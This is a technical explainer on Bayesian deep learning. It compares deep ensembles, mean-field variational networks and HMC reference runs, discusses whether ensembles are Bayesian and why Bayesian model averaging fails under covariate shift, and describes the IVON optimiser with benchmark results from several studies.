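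All the families in the table have a single peak, so none can represent several different solutions, but an ensemble of variational networks can. In the retinopathy experiment, with 30% of images referred, averaging three radial networks raised the score from 96.8% to 98.1%, compared with 97.2% for the deep ensemble of three. Training the three radial networks took 48.6 minutes per epoch in total, almost three times as long as training the deep ensemble.

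## Checking both methods against long Monte Carlo runs

Accuracy and NLL measure how well a method predicts, but not how close its predictions are to the true average over the weight posterior. To measure that, researchers need samples from the posterior, which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can provide with a great deal of computation.

### How HMC draws a sample

HMC treats the list of weights as the position of a particle and pushes the particle in a random direction. Write f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w), which is the log of the posterior up to a constant. One iteration has three steps:

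1. Draw a momentum m, with one standard normal number for each weight.
2. Move the particle in many small steps of size Δ. Each step adds (Δ/2)∇f(w) to m, then adds Δm to w, then adds (Δ/2)∇f(w) to m again, using the new w.
3. Accept the end point w′ with probability min(1, exp[f(w′) − f(w) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m′‖²]). Otherwise, count the old w again as the next sample.

Perfectly smooth motion would keep the energy, −f(w) + ½‖m‖², constant, and HMC would accept every end point. Finite steps change the energy slightly, and step 3 corrects for this. For example, a single weight with a standard normal posterior might start at w = 1 with m = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. One step gives w′ = 1.045 and m′ = 0.398. The energy rises from 0.62500 to 0.62512, so the acceptance probability is 0.9999.

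A long path makes the next sample nearly independent of the last. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* recommends a path length of πα/2, where α is the prior's standard deviation. If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation α, a path of length τ would end at

w′ = w cos(τ/α) + αm sin(τ/α)

which at τ = πα/2 is αm and no longer depends on w. In the paper's image experiments α² was 1/5 and Δ was 0.00001, so each sample took 70,248 steps. Larger steps would need less computation but lead to more rejections. The average acceptance probability was 72% at this step size and 12.5% at one fifty times larger.

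Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set, because minibatch noise would upset the energy balance that step 3 relies on. One sample therefore requires as much gradient computation as 70,248 epochs of ordinary training.

### The 2021 reference runs

The main image experiment used a ResNet-20 and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, without data augmentation. The researchers replaced batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately. They ran three chains of 290 iterations on 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning processors) and discarded the first 50 iterations of each, which left 720 samples. The runs totalled about 61 million epochs. At roughly an hour per sample, running the chains in parallel takes about 12 days.

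Nobody can prove that such chains have covered the posterior. The usual test is a statistic called R̂, which compares the variance of all chains pooled with the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains sample the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities but very large for some individual weights. The chains therefore agreed about most predictions without visiting the same weights. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) cites later doubts about whether the chains explored the full posterior. The runs are the best reference available for a network of this kind, but still an approximation.

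### How close each method came

The study used two measures of closeness to HMC. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method chooses the same class as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. If HMC gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for an image and another method gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), they agree on the class and their total variation for that image is 0.1.

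| CIFAR-10 | Epochs | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 61 million in all | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Deep ensemble, M = 50 | 25,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field Gaussian, S = 50 | 800 | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 500 | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The first row shows how closely HMC reproduces its own results, which makes that level of agreement a realistic target for the other methods. Measured by total variation, the ensemble closed 65% of the gap between one ordinary network and that target, and the mean-field network closed 47%.

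The ensemble was closer to the Monte Carlo results, but it used about 31 times as much training computation as the mean-field network. It had 50 members, ten times the usual number, and the study gives no figures for an ensemble of five. The mean-field network began from trained means and used the full KL term. The result is therefore strong evidence that a large ensemble can approximate the posterior average better than one mean-field fit, but much weaker evidence about how the two methods compare with equal training computation.

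Sampling methods that need less computation did about as well as the ensemble or better. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to minibatch training steps, had a total variation of 0.110. The paper's text ranks the ensemble ahead of SGLD on this measure, but its figures show the reverse. The best SGLD variant, which adds momentum and a cyclical learning rate, reached 0.099.

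Close agreement with HMC did not guarantee good calibration, even on ordinary test images. HMC's confidence was lower than its accuracy. The deep ensemble and the mean-field network were both more confident and better calibrated than HMC.

### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

A public contest later used the same approach, and the organisers scored teams' predictions by their distance from HMC's. First prize went to Thomas Möllenhoff, Yuesong Shen, Gian Maria Marconi, Peter Nickl and Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, according to the official page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021). Nikita Kotelevskii and Achille Thin came second, and Arnaud Delaunoy third.

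The winners used Multi-IVON, an equal mixture of separately trained variational networks. The second-place team used Multi-SWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each of several training runs. Sequential anchored ensembles, a variant of deep ensembles, came third. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) reports their scores on CIFAR-10, on medical images from MedMNIST and on regression data. The regression score is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of predictions must move to match another.

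| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST total variation | Regression distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Multi-SWAG | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensembles | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

The competition's CIFAR-10 scores are not comparable with those from the ResNet-20, because the competition prescribed a different network. The organisers' paper, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), emphasises that all the winning entries covered several peaks of the posterior. It is harder to tell whether the spread around each peak also mattered. Both entries with such spread finished ahead of the one without it, but on CIFAR-10 first and third place differed by only 1.4 percentage points of agreement, and Multi-SWAG had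 a worse total variation there than the anchored ensembles.

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov (2021) argue in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that the success of deep ensembles supports Bayesian methods, though some researchers took it as a reason to give up on them. They argue that every practical method only approximates the posterior average, so methods should be judged by how good the approximation is. If ensembles come closer than mean-field networks and also predict better, their success counts in favour of Bayesian averaging.

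Wilson and Izmailov treat the posterior average as an integral that the user must estimate from perhaps 10 to 100 points. Good points lie in regions with a lot of posterior probability and represent different functions. They need not be random samples, since a handful of random samples may include near-duplicates. Separate training runs usually find good points, while samples from a single Gaussian variational fit give similar predictions and so add little to the estimate. In a small regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov compared both methods with ten HMC chains of 500 samples each. Adding ensemble members brought the predictions much closer to HMC's, but drawing more samples from the variational fit hardly helped.

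They also dispute the argument that ensembles keep combining models when a Bayesian average would settle on one. They say that as data accumulate and the posterior narrows to a single model, the ensemble's members converge on that model too.

A more serious objection is that an ensemble doesn't converge to the posterior as the number of members, M, grows. Suppose a posterior has two equally high peaks, one four times as wide as the other, so that they contain 80% and 20% of the probability. If random starts reach each peak equally often, about half the members end up in each, however many members there are. All the members in a peak also sit at its top, so the ensemble never represents the peak's width.

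Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, trace the problem to the training objective. They consider all distributions Q over the weights and minimise

average loss under Q + λ × divergence of Q from the prior

When the loss is the NLL, the divergence is KL and λ = 1, the best Q is the weight posterior. Restricting Q to a simple family gives variational training. Ordinary deep ensembles have no divergence term, so the best Q need not be unique. If two settings of the weights have the same lowest loss, a 50:50 mixture of them is as good as a 90:10 mixture, and only the random starts and the training path determine the proportions. Wild and colleagues therefore designed an ensemble whose members interact during training, and proved that it converges to a unique best Q as the number of members and the training time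 grow.

This guarantee has not led to better predictions. McAfee and Barnes summarise work by Wild and colleagues and by D'Angelo and Fortuin, who made ensemble members repel one another, and report that neither approach beat ordinary ensembles. They suggest this may be because there are so many separate solutions. An ensemble of five or ten members covers so few of them that its behaviour in the limit hardly matters.

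Wilson and Izmailov answer the objection that deep ensembles don't converge to the posterior by pointing out that variational networks don't either, since drawing more samples only describes the fitted Gaussian more precisely. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts mean-field networks, but not ensembles, as Bayesian, though it doesn't show that an ensemble weights its solutions correctly.

Other researchers have tried to derive ensembles from Bayesian principles. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats them as an approximate Bayesian method under explicit assumptions, and proposes a variational version that needs only simple post-processing of an ordinary ensemble. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and describe the ensemble as an exact posterior average under a prior learned from the data. Their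 argument runs as follows:

1. Maximise the ELBO over both q and the prior, and allow the prior to be any distribution at all.
2. Setting the prior equal to q makes the KL term zero, which leaves only the expected log-likelihood.
3. That is highest when q puts all its probability on weights that fit the training data as well as possible.
4. These weights all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged, and q is exactly the posterior.

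An equal mixture of M best-fitting networks satisfies these conditions. A single best-fitting network also satisfies them, with the same ELBO, so the theorem cannot explain why five networks predict better than one. The theorem also requires every member to reach the maximum likelihood, which weight decay and early stopping normally prevent. A prior made up of M points, chosen after seeing the data, excludes every other setting of the weights, which is far from what most people mean by prior uncertainty.

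### Adding spread around each member

If an ensemble finds several peaks but ignores their widths, fitting a distribution around each member should improve it. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on two sets of photographs, sentences from film reviews and the energies of molecules. They trained 30 networks for each combination of data and design, and added spread to each trained network in three ways:

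- SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during further training.
- A last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the output layer, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss.
- The third method reshapes that Gaussian with a normalizing flow.

They also tried SWA, which uses only the mean of SWAG's Gaussian and so adds no spread. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), by log-likelihood on ordinary test data.

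| Members | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA, no spread | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace with a flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Spread in the weights helped single networks a great deal. With five members, SWAG still narrowly had the best average rank, but with ten or more the ordinary ensemble led. Ensembles of variational networks trained with IVON followed the same pattern. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, and for molecules some ensembles with spread in the weights stayed marginally ahead even at the largest ensemble sizes.

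Underconfidence is a likely cause. Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging well-calibrated networks produces underconfident predictions, and spread makes each member less confident even before averaging. The calibration ranks fit this explanation: from one member to twenty, the ordinary networks' ECE rank improved from 4.1 to 2.2, while the rank of the Laplace method with a flow worsened from 1.8 to 3.6. A spread that suits a single network may therefore be too large for a member of an ensemble.

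The results also agree with those from smaller ensembles. Multi-IVON beat an ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10 with five members each, and the radial networks did so on retinal photographs with three. Adding spread may therefore help when there are only a few members, but with ten or more the simpler ensemble is the better default. Data unlike the training set are a partial exception, because Jordahn and colleagues found that spread slightly improved results there, though it often worsened them on ordinary data.

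### When an accurate posterior average predicts worse

All these comparisons assume that predictions closer to the posterior average are better. HMC was indeed the most accurate method on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The study also tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the test images with added noise, blur and other damage.

| CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
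|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble, M = 50 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field Gaussian, S = 50 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| One ordinary network | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

HMC was no more accurate than one ordinary network, and both practical methods were clearly better. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. On heavily pixelated images, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for an ordinary network. When they trained smaller convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers, HMC was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than either a single network or an ensemble of ten.

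They explain the failure with pixels that are black in every training image, such as those in the corners of handwritten digit images. The weights on these pixels always multiply zero, so the data provide no information about them and their posterior is the same as their prior. Suppose a damaged image gives 100 such pixels a value of 0.5, and the prior's standard deviation is 0.3. The sum entering each hidden unit then changes by a random amount with standard deviation 0.3 × √(100 × 0.25) = 1.5. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the unused weights to zero, so the damage doesn't affect the output of a single network or of any ensemble member.

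The same thing happens with any linear dependency among the inputs. If two pixels are always equal in the training images, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights remains as uncertain as it was under the prior. When the pixels differ in a damaged image, that random difference between the weights affects the prediction.

The mean-field Gaussian's main defect can protect it here. Suppose the two weights each have a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data narrow each to 0.1 in the mean-field approximation. Their difference then has a standard deviation of only 0.14, whereas the exact posterior leaves it at 1.41. This protection does not extend to pixels that are always black, because the ELBO is highest when an unused weight's distribution matches the prior.

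Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This prior made HMC more robust. Cold posteriors were less reliable. On damaged digits, a temperature of 0.01 improved results for some kinds of noise and worsened them for changes in brightness, with no significant improvement on average.

A poor prior can therefore make a more accurate approximation less useful. Measuring the distance to HMC helps find faults in an approximation, such as missing uncertainty between clusters of data, but NLL on realistic data, including shifted data, is a better basis for choosing a method. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate task. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, HMC achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the deep ensemble.

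### A check on a small problem

A one-dimensional regression is small enough to run HMC on an ordinary computer. The setup below follows a test in the appendix of *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. The data have 40 evenly spaced values of x in each of the intervals from −10 to −6, 6 to 10 and 14 to 18. The network has three hidden layers of 100 units and takes both x and x² as inputs. The standard deviation is 0.1 for the prior and 0.02 for the noise. A network with weights drawn from the prior generates the true curve.

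1. Test the sampler without data. With the likelihood removed, every weight should have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.
2. Run two HMC chains from different random starts, with Δ = 0.00001 and 15,708 steps per iteration. Run 100 iterations and keep the last 70 samples. At one millisecond per gradient, each chain takes about 26 minutes. In the original test, HMC accepted 89 and 82 of the 100 end points.
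3. Plot the mean and standard deviation of f(x) for both chains, including the gaps between the clusters. If the chains differ visibly, run them for longer before comparing anything else.
4. Train 50 ordinary networks to minimise Σ(y − f(x))²/(2 × 0.02²) + ‖w‖²/(2 × 0.1²), which gives them the same likelihood and prior as HMC. Train one mean-field network with the same likelihood and prior and the full KL term, and draw 50 weight samples from it.
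5. At each x, sort 50 values of f(x) from HMC and 50 from the other method, and average the absolute differences between the pairs. This is a Wasserstein distance. For example, the values (1.0, 1.4, 1.8) and (1.2, 1.3, 1.4) are 0.23 apart.
6. Repeat step 5 with 5, 10 and 20 values from each method, always taking the same number from HMC. The distance between the two HMC chains, calculated in the same way, shows how much of each result is sampling error.

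If the result resembles Wilson and Izmailov's, the ensemble's distance from the long Monte Carlo run will fall as M grows, while the mean-field network's distance will soon level off, with its largest errors between the clusters.

The competition's organisers have released their HMC samples and scoring script for image classifiers, so a reader can measure agreement and total variation on CIFAR-10 without running HMC. The comparison works only with the prescribed network, because a different network has a different posterior.

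## Variational training at close to the cost of Adam

Bayes by Backprop learns the standard deviation of every weight by gradient descent, using gradients that are mostly noise. A different approach, used by a family of optimisers, is to compute each standard deviation directly from an estimate of the loss's curvature. The best-known of these optimisers is IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), and the winning entry in the NeurIPS 2021 competition used an early version of it. IVON fits a mean-field Gaussian, as Bayes by Backprop does, and differs only in how it trains it.

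### Natural gradients and VOGN

Moving the mean of a Gaussian by d changes the distribution by a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²). A move of 0.01 is a small change (0.005 nats) if σ is 0.1 but a large one (50 nats) if σ is 0.001. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't account for this difference. A natural gradient measures the length of a step by how much the distribution changes. For the mean, this amounts to multiplying the ordinary gradient by σ², so weights take smaller steps the more precisely the data determine them. Adam also scales each weight's step, using a running average of squared gradients, so programs for the two methods look much alike.

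A program can compute the standard deviations from the same information. The earlier formula for the best σ is 1/σ² = 1/s² + N × h, so a running estimate of the curvature h is enough to compute σ. The program therefore doesn't need ρ, or a gradient and learning rate for it.

VOGN (Variational Online Gauss-Newton), which Osawa and colleagues applied to ImageNet in 2019, estimates h by squaring each example's gradient and then averaging the squares. Averaging before squaring would give a different result. For two examples with gradients of 1 and −1, it would give 0 instead of 1. Deep learning libraries normally return only the minibatch's average gradient, so VOGN needs special code and more computation. According to *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, the 2024 paper that introduced IVON, a ResNet-20 took 0.68 hours to train on CIFAR-10 with VOGN and 0.38 hours with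 AdamW, a common variant of Adam. VOGN also adds a damping constant to h, although the Bayesian derivation does not include one.

IVON estimates curvature from the average gradient alone. The paper compared three estimates on the same ResNet-20:

| Curvature estimate | Accuracy | NLL | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the minibatch gradient | 88.8% | 0.464 | 363 MB |
| Average of each example's squared gradient (VOGN) | 92.4% | 0.226 | 645 MB |
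| IVON's estimate | 92.6% | 0.219 | 363 MB |

According to Team Approx-Bayes' *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2*, the group showed the similarity to Adam in 2018, matched ordinary performance on ImageNet in 2019 and solved the curvature problem in 2020.

### One step of IVON

IVON stores a mean m, an averaged gradient g and a curvature estimate h for every weight. The user chooses a learning rate α, a weight decay δ, two averaging constants β1 and β2, and an effective sample size λ, which is normally the number of training examples N. (This λ is not the KL weight from earlier sections. In IVON the KL weight is N/λ, so a larger λ means a weaker KL term.) One step runs as follows:

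1. Sample weights θ = m + σε, with a fresh standard normal number ε for each weight.
2. Compute ĝ, the gradient of the minibatch's average loss at θ.
3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ × (θ − m)/σ².
4. Update the averaged gradient, g ← β1 g + (1 − β1) ĝ, and divide it by 1 − β1ᵗ at step t to correct for starting at zero. Call the result ḡ.
5. Update the curvature, h ← β2 h + (1 − β2) ĥ + ½(1 − β2)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
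6. Update the mean, m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ).
7. Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

Step 3 works because the curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes with θ. For a quadratic loss, the gradient at θ is the gradient at m plus the curvature times (θ − m). When this sum is multiplied by (θ − m)/σ², the first term averages to zero because θ − m averages to zero, and the second averages to the curvature because (θ − m)² averages to σ². For other losses, the estimate averages to the mean curvature over the learned distribution.

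Step 5 needs its last term because a single ĥ can be negative. If a is the old h + δ and x is (1 − β2)(ĥ − h)/a, an ordinary running average would change h + δ to a(1 + x), which is negative when x is below −1. The extra term makes the new value a(1 + x + x²/2) = (a/2)(1 + (1 + x)²), which is at least a/2, so the variance stays positive.

Step 7 is the earlier formula for the best σ, because λ(h + δ) = N × h + 1/s² when λ = N and δ = 1/(λs²).

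The seedling model from the section on setting up variational training gives an example of the sizes involved. It has one weight with mean 0.5 and σ = 0.1, and a prior with s = 1. It trains on 20 examples in minibatches of two, so λ = 20, δ = 0.05 and h = 4.95. The table uses β2 = 0.99999 and α = 0.1 and treats this as the first step, so ḡ equals ĝ.

| | ε = 1.5 | ε = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled weight θ | 0.65 | 0.35 |
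| Gradient ĝ | −0.475 | −1.225 |
| Curvature estimate ĥ | −7.1 | 18.4 |
| New h | 4.9499 | 4.9501 |
| New mean m | 0.509 | 0.524 |

The true curvature for this minibatch is 2.5. Over all draws, ĥ averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 9.2. The noise that makes ρ hard to learn is still present in each estimate, but IVON averages it over about 100,000 steps when β2 = 0.99999. If the curvature stays at 2.5, h eventually settles there and σ reaches 1/√(20 × 2.55) = 0.14, the best value under the ELBO.

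### Memory, time and code

Because IVON computes σ from h, training stores four numbers per weight: m, the current gradient, g and h. Adam also stores four for an ordinary network. For a ResNet-50, these four numbers per weight take 410 MB, compared with 819 MB when Adam trains the means and standard deviations of the same mean-field Gaussian. The sampled weights take another 102 MB during the forward and backward passes.

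*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* gives these measurements:

| Network | Time, AdamW | Time, IVON | Memory, AdamW | Memory, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.38 h | 0.38 h | 1.7 GB | 1.7 GB |
| GPT-2, 125M weights | 15.0 h | 18.5 h | 21.8 GB | 23.2 GB |
| GPT-2, 355M weights | 37.5 h | 44.7 h | 23.7 GB | 27.7 GB |

IVON took 23% longer with the smaller version of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, and 19% longer with the larger. The paper attributes this to sampling and to code that was not fully optimised. Both optimisers used the same batch size and number of epochs, so in the earlier cost formula c is about 1.2 and e is 1, and one run without tuning uses about as much compute as 1.2 ordinary runs. If each tuning trial takes a tenth of a run, the total compute reaches that of a five-member ensemble only after about 30 trials.

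The change to existing PyTorch code is also small. Team Approx-Bayes replace the optimiser and wrap each forward and backward pass in a command that samples the weights.

Prediction takes no less compute than with other variational networks. The image experiments averaged predictions over 64 weight samples, which takes 12.8 times as many forward passes as a five-member ensemble. A user can instead set every weight to its mean and run one pass, which gives up the disagreement score but keeps part of the improvement.

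### The 2024 results

The largest network trained from scratch in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* was a GPT-2 with 773 million weights, which is small for a language model today. It reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON, compared with 13.0 with AdamW. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so the difference is 0.03 nats per token. IVON also lowered perplexity from 14.5 to 14.1 for the 355M model and from 18.1 to 17.9 for the 125M model. IVON's settings came from a grid search on a smaller model and AdamW's from earlier work, so tuning may explain part of these small gains.

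On ImageNet the paper trained a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the stronger of the two ordinary optimisers here.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, weights at their means | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

More than two-thirds of the NLL improvement over SGD is already there with the weights at their means. Training with noisy weights therefore seems to find better means, perhaps because it favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. Sampling contributes most of the improvement in calibration. The paper did not train an ImageNet ensemble, but it did so for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

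| Method | Networks | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1 | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 | 0.139 |
| VOGN | 1 | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.008 | 0.111 |
| IVON, weights at their means | 1 | 92.5% | 0.256 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| IVON | 1 | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.108 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
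| Multi-IVON | 5 | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 | 0.087 |

Bayes by Backprop and IVON both fit a mean-field Gaussian and started from the same distribution, but only IVON improved on SGD. The large difference between their results must come mostly from the training method, so poor results with Bayes by Backprop are weak evidence against mean-field Gaussians in general.

One IVON network did not match an ensemble of five ordinary networks. The rule that the Brier score of an M-member ensemble improves in proportion to 1 − 1/M gives a rough estimate of how many members it did match. Fitted to the SGD and ensemble rows, the rule predicts a Brier score of 0.107 for two members, almost exactly IVON's score. The same calculation for NLL puts IVON between two members (0.232) and three (0.213). On this task, IVON therefore performed about as well as two or three ensemble members and took about as much training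 as one, but it used 64 forward passes per prediction.

Multi-IVON, the average of five separately trained IVON networks, had the best NLL and Brier score but a worse ECE than either the ensemble or a single IVON network. Averaging well-calibrated networks probably made the predictions underconfident again. The paper does not test whether temperature scaling corrects this. In the competition's task of matching HMC, Multi-IVON with the 2024 algorithm did slightly worse than the winning entry on CIFAR-10 (78.2% agreement compared with 78.7%) and better on medical images and regression.

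The gains were not universal. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, a ResNet-20 trained with SGD had a better NLL than one trained with IVON (1.989 against 2.017) and a much better ECE (0.020 against 0.060). For a small recurrent network that classified film reviews, averaging 64 samples instead of using the means lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.7%. SWAG did notably better than IVON on severely damaged CIFAR-10 images, and SWAG and VOGN were about as good as IVON at detecting photographs from other datasets.

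The paper also reports fine-tuning all 440 million weights of the language model DeBERTaV3 on eight text tasks. IVON matched or beat the paper's own AdamW runs on all but one task. However, another group had earlier published AdamW scores, which those runs failed to reproduce, that were at least as high as IVON's on every task.

### λ, β2 and h0

IVON removes the separate learning rate for σ but adds a starting value h0 for the curvature. h0, λ and δ together determine the starting σ. The table shows results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with the starting σ calculated from λ = 50,000 and δ = 0.0002.

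| h0 | Starting σ | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 |

At h0 = 0.001 the NLL is log 10, so the network learned nothing. A large starting σ causes the same failure in Bayes by Backprop. Setting h0 too high does less damage because it only makes the samples more alike, so it is safer to start a search from the high end.

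The same h0 can work well with a larger λ. The GPT-2 runs used h0 = 0.001 without failing, because their training set is far larger than CIFAR-10. With λ = 10 million, h0 = 0.001 gives a starting σ of 0.01. Anyone moving to a new dataset should therefore recalculate the starting σ before reusing an old h0.

For fine-tuning on very small datasets, *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* recommends setting λ above N, which makes short runs more stable. If λ is too small, the weights become noisy and training can fail. If it is too large, the samples become nearly identical.

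The paper recommends β2 = 0.99999 and warns that 0.999 or 0.9999 can make training unstable. Ignoring the correction term, averaging at 0.99999 is so slow that h still contains 37% of its starting value, h0, after 100,000 steps (the length of the GPT-2 runs). After 500 steps it contains 99.5%, so σ is effectively fixed in advance. A short run may therefore need a lower β2, despite the risk of instability.

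The other settings mostly carry over from ordinary training. On ResNets, IVON works well with SGD's learning rate and weight decay. Transformers need a much larger learning rate than with AdamW (0.3 instead of 0.0006 for the smallest GPT-2). They also usually need a limit of about 0.001 on each element of ḡ/(h + δ). The experiments on small images are good evidence that settings transfer between networks and datasets, since the paper tuned them only for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and reused them for the others.

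The paper reports that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation and leaves the reasons to future research. The ImageNet ResNet-50 used filter response normalisation instead, so an engineer whose network contains batch normalisation may have to change the design and retrain it.

### Tests by other groups

Two studies from 2026 found clear improvements on audio tasks. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio and text model, to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. The study trained only small adapters (LoRA) and averaged results over ten random seeds. Coverage is the share of questions the model can answer, taking its most confident answers first, while keeping its error rate below 5%.

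| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.5% | 0.87 | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| IVON, weights at their means | 81.0% | 0.67 | 11.2% | 56.2% |
| IVON, eight samples | 81.0% | 0.61 | 9.5% | 58.4% |

As on ImageNet, most of the improvement in NLL did not require sampling. With four samples or fewer, accuracy and coverage could be lower than with the means alone. Chen used λ = 10 million for about 8,100 training questions, a KL weight of 0.0008. The result therefore supports IVON as a practical optimiser but provides little evidence about the standard ELBO. Chen did not train an ensemble for comparison.

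In *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, Abdennadher and Garner (2026) trained spiking networks, whose units communicate in on-off pulses, to recognise short spoken words. On a dataset with 35 keywords, IVON with λ = N and 20 samples raised accuracy from 77.0% to 79.9% and reduced ECE from 0.022 to 0.013. On spoken digits, it reduced NLL from 0.055 to 0.023. The baseline networks used larger minibatches and dropout, so the optimiser may not account for the whole difference. Keeping IVON stable also required freezing the running averages of batch normalisation.

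The worst result comes from a regression network with only 83 weights, which Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) fitted to 200 points in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*. They searched more than a hundred combinations of IVON's learning rate, β2 and δ, then trained with the best one on 20 new datasets. IVON diverged on 14 of them. On the other six, its median NLL outside the training range was 2.11, compared with 0.79 for their proposed method over all 20.

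This failure is limited evidence about larger networks. Each epoch was a single step on all 200 points, so a run had only 500 steps, whereas IVON's developers trained their image classifiers and GPT-2 models for 100,000 steps or more. Their shortest fine-tuning runs had about 800 steps, but started from trained networks. The search stopped at β2 = 0.9999, which the developers describe as sometimes unstable, and did not vary h0 or λ. Herbrich and colleagues also describe IVON's h as an average of squared gradients, the estimate that did worst in the ResNet-20 comparison, so their code may differ from the published algorithm. Even so, a diligent search failed to find reliable settings for a simple problem. Team Approx-Bayes write that they now rarely have difficulty tuning IVON, but most of their published experiments used far larger networks.

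*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, October 2026) reports the least encouraging result on sampling. The paper studies TabICLv2, a network that predicts the missing labels in a partly labelled table in one pass. It is trained on synthetic tables, which a program can generate without limit. The next table gives relative improvements in log-likelihood on 30 real classification datasets. The ensembles had eight members (four for the largest size), and IVON used 64 samples.

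| Weights per network | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | IVON, 1,000 rows | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | IVON, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10% | 2.48% | 2.65% | −0.24% |
| 2 million | 2.89% | 0.65% | 2.56% | −0.04% |
| 7.5 million | 2.67% | 0.44% | 2.82% | −0.14% |
| 9 million | 1.69% | 0.18% | 1.81% | −0.06% |

The last two columns show results on tables larger than any used in training, which had at most 1,024 rows. Averaging samples did not help on these larger tables, and its benefit on smaller tables nearly vanished as the networks grew, while the ensembles improved in every case.

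These columns do not compare the two methods directly. The ensemble's improvement is over its average member, while IVON's is over the network with its mean weights, which may already be better than an ordinary network. But IVON had no shortage of training, since each network trained for 200,000 to 300,000 steps, 0.8 to 2.1 times the maximum for all members of the corresponding ensemble combined. With unlimited data, λ has no natural value, so Hülskamp and colleagues had to search for one.

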